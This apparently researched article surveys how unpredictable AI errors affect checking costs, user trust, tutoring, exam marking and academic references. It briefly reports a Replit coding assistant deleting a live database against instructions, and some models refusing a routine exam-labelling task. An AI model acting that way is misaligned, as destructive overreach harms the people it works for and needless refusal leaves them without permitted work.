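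GPT-6.2 Astra's 3,264 attempts in Humanity's First Exam covered only 544 prompts, and repeated attempts at one prompt are not independent, so even a perfect score would support only a claim that the error rate on such prompts is below about 0.55%. The trials also have to be a random sample of the work the system will do, and a new version of the model needs a new test.

A user doesn't always need such a low error rate. Checking stops being worthwhile when the rate is below c/L, and showing that it is takes about 3L/c trials without an error. In the photograph example, where L is 15 times c, that is 45 trials. If L were 1,000 times c, it would be 3,000. Each trial needs a check, so the whole test costs about 3L, as much as three missed errors. The test is worth running for a company with a million photographs, but not for someone with fifty.

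Predictable systems need testing too. The user who checks only the night photographs has to know that the daytime counts are correct. But that test is easier to pass, because the daytime counts contain no errors. A test of 45 random counts from the system that can fail anywhere would probably find two or three errors.

### When predictability matters less

Predictability matters little when mistakes do little harm. In the photograph example, both systems cost the same if a missed error costs 2 or less, because checking then never saves money, even at night. Someone who asks a chatbot for twenty cat names loses nothing if one is silly, so they have no need to predict which one it will be.

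Cheap checks have a similar effect. If a program can check each count for 0.01, checking all 1,000 costs 10, compared with 1 for the night photographs alone. The ratio is still ten to one, but few people would choose a system over a difference of 9. This helps explain why models can be very useful for programming, where running the code exposes many of the mistakes.

The added cost also depends on who would do the work without the AI. If an employee would also make 50 mistakes in 1,000 photographs, scattered just as randomly, replacing the employee with the AI doesn't add to the cost of unpredictable errors. In Humanity's First Exam, most of the models made fewer mistakes than people, so comparing them with a perfect worker would be unfair. An employee's mistakes may still cost less if colleagues know from experience where to look for them.

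The example also treats every missed error as equally harmful, which can make unpredictable errors look less serious than they are. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures by AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

The checking rule still works if L is the average loss per error, but users may misjudge that average. Suppose 99 out of 100 errors cost $1 and the other costs $10,000. The average loss is about $101, so with an error rate of 5% the expected loss is about $5 per answer, and a check that costs $1 is well worth it. But a user who has seen 20 errors has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of having seen only $1 errors, and would then conclude that checking isn't worthwhile. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their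 overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

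## How do people's trust and use change after an easy mistake?

People tend to lose more trust in a system when it fails at something easy than when it fails at something hard. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this with an automated aid that helped people detect targets but missed either easy or difficult ones. People who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials. Their overall performance suffered, presumably because they most needed help on those trials. In a second experiment, easy errors were about as harmful whether the aid missed a target or reported one that wasn't there.

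When a person misses an obvious target, colleagues have good reason to doubt what that person says about faint ones, because the cause may be tiredness or poor eyesight. A machine may miss an obvious target for a reason that doesn't affect how well it detects faint ones, so the same loss of trust may not be warranted. Madhavan and colleagues therefore suggested telling operators specifically what an aid does badly, so that they could judge when it was more accurate than they were.

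### Algorithm aversion

People also turn away from machines after seeing them make mistakes on hard tasks. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict, from their applications, how well business students had done, or to predict how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Before choosing, different groups saw how accurate the model had been, how accurate the person had been, both, or neither.

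The model forecast more accurately than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and almost twice as large on the airline task. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was generally true even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen only the model's results. People's confidence in themselves was only slightly lower if they had seen their own results (2.47, compared with 2.70), and that difference could be due to chance. They would have earned $1.78 on average using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own.

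These weren't errors on easy items, because nobody can predict a student's success exactly from eight facts. But the participants' other answers suggest why easy errors might be worse. They thought the model was better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes, and that people were better at learning from mistakes. An obvious mistake contradicts the first belief, and the second gives them little reason to expect the model to improve. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms partly because of the second belief, and are more willing to use an algorithm when told it can learn. The belief is less clearly wrong about chatbots, which may repeat a mistake that the user corrected in an earlier conversation.

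The aversion may have more to do with obvious mistakes than with machines. In more recent experiments, blatant mistakes put people off a predictive model and a language model more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot, but participants also avoided a person who had made the same blatant mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same three researchers who had described the aversion, found that people will still use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

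### Human projection

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that the difficulty of the failed task matters because of "human projection", the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for an AI system.

The theory starts with how people judge each other. Suppose a teacher knows that a new student is either strong or weak, with equal probability. A strong student gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak student gets 80% and 10% right. If the student fails an easy question, Bayes' rule gives

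P(strong, given a failure on an easy question) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 5%

The table shows what the teacher should expect after seeing one answer.

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong | Expected success on another easy question | Expected success on another hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 90% | 35% |
| Failure on an easy question | 5% | 81% | 12% |
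| Failure on a hard question | 31% | 86% | 25% |
| Success on an easy question | 55% | 91% | 38% |
| Success on a hard question | 86% | 96% | 53% |

Failing an easy question is strong evidence of low ability, and passing a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. Passing an easy question or failing a hard one is weaker evidence, because strong and weak students alike often do both.

The second part of the theory applies this reasoning to AI:

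perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

where λ, the degree of projection, lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, a user judges a chatbot exactly as the teacher judges the student. This goes wrong when the questions that people find easy aren't the ones the chatbot finds easy. Dreyfuss and Raux don't insist that projection is a bias, because someone who knows little about an AI system may have no better guide. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid these mistakes, but might take much longer to learn anything useful.

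To test the theory, the researchers took 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from an international school test and measured how many adults got each one wrong. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, got 82% of them right, and its accuracy was almost the same on questions people found easy and questions they found hard. But the 911 people who predicted its answers expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

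Participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one question and revised their prediction for another, which was always hard. A failure lowered their predictions more if the failed question was easy. The estimates imply that predictions fell about 5 percentage points more after ChatGPT failed a question that 9% of people got wrong than after it failed one that 77% got wrong. This effect is modest, but it might have been larger if participants had been predicting an easy question, since a failure on an easy question may seem less relevant to a hard one.

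Projection is so misleading here because accuracy stays flat as questions get harder for people. This isn't true of all tasks, since the models that Zhou and colleagues tested did get worse on questions that people found harder.

### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to one in a collection and returns an answer that people have already checked, instead of writing a new one. When it fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question.

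Some of these failures look much stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, answers about where to install the seat and about brands of baby food are equally useless, but the first is understandable and the second is much odder. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations that differed in this way. In each pair, users asked the same thing in different words and parents rated the two answers as equally useless, but one misunderstanding was more like a mistake a reasonable person might make.

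Then 905 current or expecting parents each read three conversations in which Dewey answered well, followed by two in which it failed. About half saw the more reasonable version of the failures, and the rest saw the stranger version. The strange failures reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones (p = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the result for use is much less certain than the one for choice of link.

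According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the strange answers were not a sign that Dewey was worse overall, because Dewey measures the similarity of two texts differently than people do. The strange answers may even have been less harmful than errors that are harder to spot. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food will notice the mistake immediately, while an answer about the right product but the wrong model could lead to a bad purchase. If people lose the most trust over obvious errors, their trust will be a poor guide to how much damage a system's errors do.

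### An experiment in which easy errors cost no more

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people don't penalize an AI more for failing at easy tasks than at hard ones. The researchers showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

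Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time it succeeded. For each diagram, the software drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Participants had a reason to bid what a try was worth to them, because their bid affected only whether they bought it, not how much they paid.

People bid less after seeing more errors, with an average of $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Those who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, compared with $0.25 for those who had seen errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had expected easy errors to reduce use significantly more than hard ones.

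The result doesn't rule out a small effect. The study was designed to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and given the statistical uncertainty, the true penalty for easy errors could be up to about 3 cents, which is as much as the drop from one error to three.

The bids were also a fairly insensitive measure. Someone trying to maximise their average winnings would bid $0.50 times the chance of success. By that formula, a bid of $0.27 after nine successes out of ten implies a 54% chance, and a bid of $0.21 after five out of ten implies 42%. The observed success rate fell by 40 points, but the implied chance fell by only 12. People may have disliked the risk of losing money or doubted their ability to write good instructions. If four extra failures changed the bids so little, the difficulty of the failed diagrams would probably have little effect too.

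### Why the results differ

Easy errors may change what people believe about a system but not whether they use it, though this can't be the whole explanation. Anthis and colleagues found some support for the idea. In questionnaires before and after the task, participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", and easy errors lowered these ratings significantly more than hard ones did (p = 0.036). People's use of a technology also doesn't always depend on what they believe about it. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) points out that people may use a technology because it is convenient, because their employer requires it or because they have no alternative. But errors have changed behaviour too. Easy errors made people disagree with the target-detection aid, and strange errors made them less likely to choose the parenting chatbot. Another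 possible explanation is that people act differently when they have to pay.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that the pattern of errors also matters. They distinguish alignment, which is how well a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what the user expects, from clarity, which is how sure the user is about what the tool can do. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it does. In the diagram experiment, the tool's successes and failures were easy to make sense of because participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which grouped the failures at one end. Someone who saw the tool fail on the five simplest diagrams could conclude that it was bad at simple diagrams, and might then bid less on those and more on complex ones, leaving their average bid about the same.

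The parents had no such pattern to learn from two odd answers. Clarity would also help explain the assembly-line game of Bansal and colleagues, where players could learn to avoid an AI's mistakes when the mistakes followed a simple, consistent rule. But people using the target-detection aid seem to have carried their distrust from easy trials to difficult ones, even though all its misses were on easy trials. To test the idea, Anthis and colleagues propose making the errors random, or linking them to something inconspicuous such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect this to reduce use more than easy errors did. If they are right, people mind not knowing when a tool will fail more than they mind it failing at something simple.

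Familiarity with AI may matter too. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. After five easy errors, they also bid 9 cents less than people who followed AI daily or weekly. People who followed AI more than rarely showed no significant difference between easy and hard errors, perhaps because they already knew that AI systems fail at simple things. This analysis was exploratory and compared many subgroups, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it. It also measured how much people read and watched about AI, not how much they used it.

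A simpler explanation is that the easy and hard tasks weren't very different in difficulty. A diagram with seven boxes takes longer to draw than one with three, but most people could manage either. Dreyfuss and Raux compared questions that almost everyone could answer with questions that most people got wrong, and even then the extra penalty for an easy failure was only about 5 points. Together, the studies suggest that people penalise easy errors more, but that the extra penalty can be small compared with the effect of more errors.

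### Trust gained from hard questions

Human projection can also make people trust a system too much. In the mathematics experiment, a success on a question that 87% of people got wrong raised predictions by about 13 points more than a success on one that only 7% got wrong. Question difficulty made a bigger difference after a success than after a failure. As in the calculus example from Vafa and colleagues, people who see a model do something hard assume it can also do the easier things people normally learn first.

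Dreyfuss and Raux use a simple model to show how this leads to bad decisions about which work to give to AI. A company has easy and hard tasks, and an AI system is better than its staff only at the hard ones, so the best policy is to use the AI for those and leave the easy tasks to people. But a manager who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI ends up using it for everything or for nothing. If the AI beats the staff at hard tasks, the manager concludes that it is more able overall and so must be better at easy tasks too. If the AI looks less able than the staff, the manager stops using it and then sees no further results that might change this opinion.

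In one experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 mathematics problems one by one to a person or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. Half of the problems were at grade-school level, where people succeeded 78% of the time, and half were at high-school level, where people succeeded 23% of the time. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

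| Final choice | Easy problems solved (of 10) | Hard problems solved (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |

For about half of the participants, the AI was named Morgan, had a human-like logo and showed its answers as if someone were typing them. The others saw a "black box" with no human features. With Morgan, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% with the black box (p = 0.016). The best choice was more common with the black box, at 73% compared with 55% with Morgan (p = 0.046).

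The black-box presentation also made people expect less of the AI before they saw any results. This accounts for part of the difference, but an effect remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for those expectations. An earlier sample of 309 people also chose the AI for everything less often when it was presented as a black box, but they didn't make the best choice more often. The researchers think many of these participants misjudged which problems were hard for people, so for the second sample they added the school levels to the descriptions. The evidence that a less human presentation prevents overuse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to good decisions.

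In this example, using the AI for everything gave 1.2 fewer correct answers out of 20 than the best choice, while not using it at all gave 4.3 fewer. This comparison would change if a wrong answer to an easy problem did serious harm. Dreyfuss and Raux also work out how people's use changes as the technology improves, if they assume that problems that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. These people adopt it too late, because early failures on easy problems make it look incapable, and then use it for too much.

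Current models are much better at easy questions than GPT-3.5 was, so people may no longer overestimate them on average. But someone with time to check only a few answers will naturally check the answers to questions they would find hard themselves. They might carefully check a logical deduction but accept a count of objects in a picture, even though the count is more likely to be wrong.

People use AI for easy tasks more than they expect to. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted on average that they would use AI for 20% of easy tasks, but people who had the option used it for 38%. For difficult tasks, the predicted figure was 46% and the actual figure was 57%. Errors on easy tasks therefore have more opportunities to occur than people realise, though this doesn't show that people accepted the answers unchecked.

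### How trust recovers

Whether a mistake has a lasting effect depends on what happens afterwards. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) tracked 75 people's trust in an automated aid over 40 rounds of a memory task. In each round, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

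Wrong advice lowered trust by between 3.7 and 5.0 points on average, depending on the circumstances, and right advice raised it by between 1.2 and 1.9. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey likewise found that an aid's failures affect trust more than its correct recommendations do. Taking the middle of Yang and colleagues' figures, one piece of wrong advice costs about 4.3 points and one piece of right advice earns about 1.6, so it takes about three right answers to make up for a wrong one. If r is the share of advice that is right, trust grows over time when

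1.6 × r > 4.3 × (1 − r)

which means when r is above about 73%. The final ratings fit this reasonably well. Average trust ended at 57 for an aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for one that was right 80% of the time, and 82 for one that was right 90% of the time.

The details also fit human projection. When people followed wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they had first chosen the right picture and by 4.2 if they had first chosen the wrong one, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Trust fell less, by 3.7 points, when they ignored the wrong advice and got the answer right. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a person's mistake and by 1.2 when the person already had the right answer.

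If chatbot users reacted in the same way, a model that was wrong once in 50 answers would regain the lost trust after about three right answers, and the other 46 would build further trust. This extrapolates far beyond an experiment that lasted about half an hour, and trust can't keep rising at the same rate. But users may end up trusting the model more than this calculation suggests. Yang and colleagues' participants learned after every round whether their final choice was right, while someone who asks a chatbot to count objects may never find out that the count was wrong. An unnoticed error doesn't lower trust and may even raise it.

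An explanation can help trust recover. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), an experiment with 38 people, trust in a robot dropped after the robot did something to break it, then began to recover. By the end, people who had heard an explanation from the robot trusted it almost as much as before, with an average score of 7.89. Trust among the others had recovered only partly, to 6.21. But restoring trust is useful only if the robot deserves it, and a convincing explanation doesn't make the next error less likely.

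There is little evidence from longer periods of real use. The closest is *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people about AI and problem-solving in three waves. Participants developed clearer views on when using AI was acceptable, but they may have come to over-rely on it for complex technical tasks, trusting it beyond their ability to check the results. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, analysed 230,576 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025. Trust and distrust were nearly balanced throughout, with trust slightly ahead, and the balance shifted around major model releases. Neither study shows how one person's trust changes after a particular mistake.

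Nobody seems to have followed the same users for weeks after an error on an easy question to see whether they kept using the system or checked it more carefully. Asking users wouldn't be enough, because their answers can be inconsistent. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants who said they checked a model's output completely also reported accepting its summaries uncritically. The study recommends comparing survey answers with chat logs, which would show what people did after the model got something wrong.

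## What do such errors do in teaching and assessment?

An error that is obvious to a teacher may not be obvious to a learner. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up for their students, gives an example of a "missed error" in which a student writes 7 × 8 = 54 and the chatbot replies, "Exactly right, well done." The student probably made the mistake because they are still learning multiplication tables, so they have no reason to doubt the reply.

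*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a real case from computer science. A student wrote that some code copied a list and left out the items that weren't text. The code actually left out the items that were text, but the AI tutor judged the explanation conceptually correct. The student noticed the mistake only after the tutor showed some model answers.

An AI tutor can also object to correct work. Education Next's *Generative AI in Education*, an opinion piece, describes an algebra session in which Khanmigo, Khan Academy's chatbot tutor, hinted that the writer's correct reasoning was wrong without saying where. The writer knew enough algebra to ignore the hint, but a 13-year-old new to the subject would probably look for a mistake.

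### Errors planted in a tutor's answers

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested how well learners cope with such errors. They built a chatbot tutor for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics it taught. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines for help. A button under every chatbot reply let them report a problem, and they earned a small bonus for using it correctly. A comparison group had a chatbot without the errors.

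According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in the error-free group. The drop was larger for people who already knew less about statistics, though the university's account doesn't give the size of the difference. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew, which is sensible only for people who know the subject well. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did.

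Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the practice results suggest that most didn't notice. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because the study was quasi-experimental. The gap shows the harm only on topics where the chatbot was wrong, so the average harm across a whole course would be much smaller. If a tutor misstated one topic in a hundred, and each misstatement lowered the score on that topic by 35 points, the average score would fall by about a third of a point, but the student would still have learned something false without knowing which topic it concerned.

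Textbooks contain errors too, but every reader sees the same ones. If each of 30 students has an independent 15% chance of reporting a mistake, there is a 99% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.85³⁰), and the teacher can then correct it for everyone. A chatbot answers each student separately, so only one student may see a given error.

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), by the same team, tested two changes to the chatbot. Shorter replies helped learners notice logical errors, but didn't make them consult other resources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners accepted fewer wrong replies, but the effects on learning were mixed. This isn't very surprising, because a warning on every reply doesn't help learners decide which ones to check.

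People who already know a subject are much better at catching wrong answers. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (2026), Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong. All of them had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or electromagnetism, and they rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time. But the survey asked them to judge every solution, which probably made them more suspicious than someone doing homework. Their knowledge may therefore explain only part of the difference from Li's learners.

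### Errors by tutors in classrooms

False statements can be very rare in practice. In a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors checked every message that LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, drafted for students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that they found factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts (0.14%). One of the five was a request to explain why the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3 before sending it. A student who is unsure about common factors could take such an error seriously.

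The LearnLM figure counts only errors in what the model wrote, so a school that chooses a tutor for its low rate of false statements could still get one that misses many of its pupils' mistakes. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) studied children who shared their screens with Google's Gemini while programming in Scratch, a language for beginners. The researchers recorded whether Gemini identified a mistake, missed one or reported one that didn't exist. In the classroom part of the study, it correctly identified a mistake in 151 of 1,170 coded cases (12.9%) and only hinted at one in another 33 (2.8%). These figures don't show what share of the mistakes it caught, because the child may have made no mistake in many of the other cases.

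### One exam, twelve models, three runs

Teachers also want help with exam paperwork. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment*, gave twelve models a 60-question endocrinology exam and asked them to fill in a table with eight facts about each question, such as its type, chapter and marks, rather than answer it. Each model did this three times through its ordinary website. A question counted as a success only if all eight entries were right, and a run that produced nothing scored zero.

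Five of the twelve models succeeded on more than 90% of the questions, and the other seven on less than 70%. The table shows seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Accuracy in completed runs | Success over all three runs | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | None |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.4% | 99.4% | A few wrong entries |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 66.7% | Refused the file in one run |
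| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 66.7% | Stopped with no output in one run |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 33.3% | Refused the task in two runs |
| MedSeek V1.0 | 98.3% | 32.8% | Produced nothing in two runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.6% | 25.6% | Shortened or rewrote entries |

GLM, Kimi, Gemini and MedSeek were all excellent when they finished, but GLM and Kimi finished only two times in three, and Gemini and MedSeek one time in three. A single test could have put any of them among the best if it fell on a run that finished. If those rates are typical, a single round of tests has about a 95% chance of making at least one of the four look excellent (1 − (1/3)² × (2/3)²). On a pass^k measure with k = 3, all four would score zero.

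Three runs can show that a tool can fail, but they are too few to show that it is safe. A model that failed 63% of the time would still pass all three runs about one time in twenty (0.37³). Some of the failures came from the websites rather than the models. That makes little difference to a teacher with a deadline, but the same model might do better elsewhere.

A wrong label is more worrying than an empty table because it is harder to notice. The examiner had labelled the first question "aware", the lowest of three levels of knowledge, but four models changed this to "master", the highest, in the table. An examiner who used the table to balance easy and hard questions in a future exam could have found the change only by comparing the labels one by one. Zhang and colleagues found this on only one question, so it is weak evidence of how common such changes are.

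### Marking the same script again

An AI that marks the same exams twice gives fairly similar totals when the marking rules are detailed. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 marked 15 handwritten computer graphics exams twice, a week apart. The two totals differed by 0.78 marks out of 20 on average and by 2 at most, and no student's grade changed. Agreement was much worse on the one question that asked for a drawing, where the two marks matched on only 5 of the 15 exams.

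Claude gave different marks to 3 of 75 multiple-choice answers, though marking these mostly means seeing which option the student chose. On two papers in another part of the study, it sometimes read an answer the student had crossed out instead of the corrected one. After a review of the marking, AlGhamdi corrected seven of Claude's grades and eleven of the human markers' grades, and the published results use the corrected grades.

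In a larger test, small differences in marking could change whether a student passed. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that marked 435 exam scripts four times, using 28 yes-or-no criteria. 49% of students received the same total every time, and 94.7% either passed every time or failed every time. The other 23 students passed in some runs and failed in others, and a university that ran the system only once could not identify them.

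An AI marker can give an essay the same mark every time and still be wrong. *AI in University Assessment*, by ai@cam, from a project led by the University of Cambridge, reports that AI marks matched the degree band given by human markers for only 35–63% of essays, depending on the university. According to 张's (2026) report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, *学术评判中，“AI考官”能被委以重任吗*, the models gave almost identical marks when given the same essay again. They tended to mark strong essays down and weak ones up, and to reward length and complex sentences. A student with a first-class essay could therefore lose marks for the same bad reason each time it was marked.

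An essay's mark can depend more on which model marks it than on variation between runs of the same model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 977 essays written for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, using its scale of 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, though their rankings of the essays matched human rankings about equally well. Replacing a model with a newer version shifted marks by up to 133 points, so two students could get quite different marks for equally good work if one submitted it before an update and the other after. Averaging several runs made the marks more stable but not more accurate. Re-marking the same 20 essays after each update was a better safeguard and detected four of the five shifts that Sunkavalli studied.

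### Appeals against a wrong mark

Running the same model again is a poor way to handle an appeal. It can't correct an error that the model makes every time, and it makes borderline results depend on chance. If any of the 23 students had failed on the first run, they might have passed by asking for another run, while a student with equally good work who accepted the first result would still have failed.

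The model's explanation may not help either. AlGhamdi checked the feedback that Claude wrote where students had lost marks and found 92.8% of it accurate. For the drawing question, however, only 3 of 11 explanations were accurate, while 4 were partly accurate and 4 were wrong. A student challenging a low mark for a drawing would usually have started from a faulty explanation.

In England and Wales, AI marking could also change which appeals are possible. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) explains that the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints, can't consider matters of academic judgement. This protects universities because the judgement comes from an expert who has looked at the work. But the adjudicator can examine whether an expert formed a view at all, because that is a question of fact. A university that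 lets AI decide marks may therefore find it harder to reject an appeal. This is Wonkhe's reading of the rules, and the case it cites doesn't settle the point because the university denied that AI had written the feedback.

Ofqual (2026), which regulates school exams and other qualifications in England, is stricter. It confirms in a working paper on marking that using AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark does not comply with its regulations. Wonkhe quotes the same paper as saying that there is "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every answer, and the AI's mark may still sway the reviewer. Ofqual's rule makes someone responsible for each mark but can't guarantee that they will notice a wrong one.

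Texas uses an automated engine to score written answers on its school tests. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026. People did all the rescoring and raised more than 13,300 scores, or about one in five if each request concerned one score. The changes also raised the state's ratings of 11 school districts and campuses, according to Menchaca's *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (2026).

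Computers had given 58% of the scores that went up, and people the other 42%. Computers may have scored an even larger share of the answers that schools challenged, so this doesn't show that they were worse. State officials say that the engine is not generative AI, so the results are not evidence about chatbots. They do show a problem with relying on appeals to correct marks. Requests rose as more districts heard that they could ask, and students with wrong scores kept them if their district didn't ask.

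### Learning by finding AI's mistakes

Some teachers use the errors as an exercise, asking students to find the flaw in a confident answer. This makes students think about the subject, and may teach them not to believe everything a chatbot tells them. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, suggests that errors could even strengthen learning when students confidently recognize them. It also suggests that the lasting harm will come from convincing but wrong explanations, because students absorb these without noticing. Both suggestions are plausible, but the study didn't measure either effect on learning.

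The exercise can fail for the students who most need it. *VArsity* (2025) describes a power engineering class in which 30 students had to find three errors in a ChatGPT answer. Eleven students found all three, twelve found one or two, and seven found none. One student solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's answer, got the same wrong result, and didn't know what to do next. In class, a teacher can go through the errors afterwards, but nobody does this when a student uses a chatbot at home. The counts don't show whether the exercise made anyone better at finding errors later.

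Lessons about AI errors may mislead students about when those errors occur. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool in which children write instructions for their own chatbot. If the instructions are vague or inconsistent, the tool secretly rewrites the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong, and it stops once the instructions improve. This gives children practice with believable errors, but it could also lead them to think that good instructions prevent errors, when even the best models get some clear, simple questions wrong.

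Too much suspicion is also a problem. The engineering students in Deutsch and Oca's survey rejected 21% of the correct solutions. If they judged 1,000 answers from a tutor that was wrong 5% of the time, they would reject about 46 of the 50 wrong answers and 200 of the 950 right ones, so about four out of five rejections would be mistaken. Experience with AI doesn't seem to be enough to improve their judgement, since the students who used it most often were worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The survey covered only 38 students and four solutions, so this is weak evidence.

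Presenting the AI as a fellow student may work better than presenting it as an expert. In *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), physics students discussed their own misconceptions with an "AI peer". The researchers found that this preserved learning and made the AI's accuracy less important. This fits Li's finding that people who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly.

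Such exercises are probably safest with material students have already learned. The computer engineering students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) most often caught errors in coding and technical topics, which they knew well. Li similarly suggests waiting to use chatbots on a topic until students know the basics. But students who become good at finding mistakes in familiar material may be no better at finding them in a new subject, where a tutor would be most useful.

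## What do such errors do in research?

Researchers know their subjects far better than students do, but this doesn't help them much with the routine parts of a paper. A specialist in bone disease may see at once that an argument is bad, but has to open the original paper to check whether an earlier trial had 17 or 32 people in its control group.

Such details matter because later work builds on them. A meta-analysis, for example, combines the results of many studies into one estimate, using a few numbers copied from each. People who use the estimate depend on those numbers but rarely look at them. Human projection makes this worse, because someone who has just watched a model finish a difficult derivation will probably check the derivation rather than the sample sizes.

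### References to papers that don't exist

Anyone can check a reference by typing its title into a search engine, so if a published paper contains an invented one, probably nobody checked it. Inventing a reference is not quite a failure on an easy question, though, because it is the checking that is easy.

GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, looked for such references in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Its software flagged references that it couldn't find on the web or in academic databases, and people then checked each flag. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), these checks found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1% of the papers. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of the 53.

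Fabricated references have quickly become more common. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. At SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. One reference in that study had a real title and the correct venue but named the wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field, so it might look right even to an expert.

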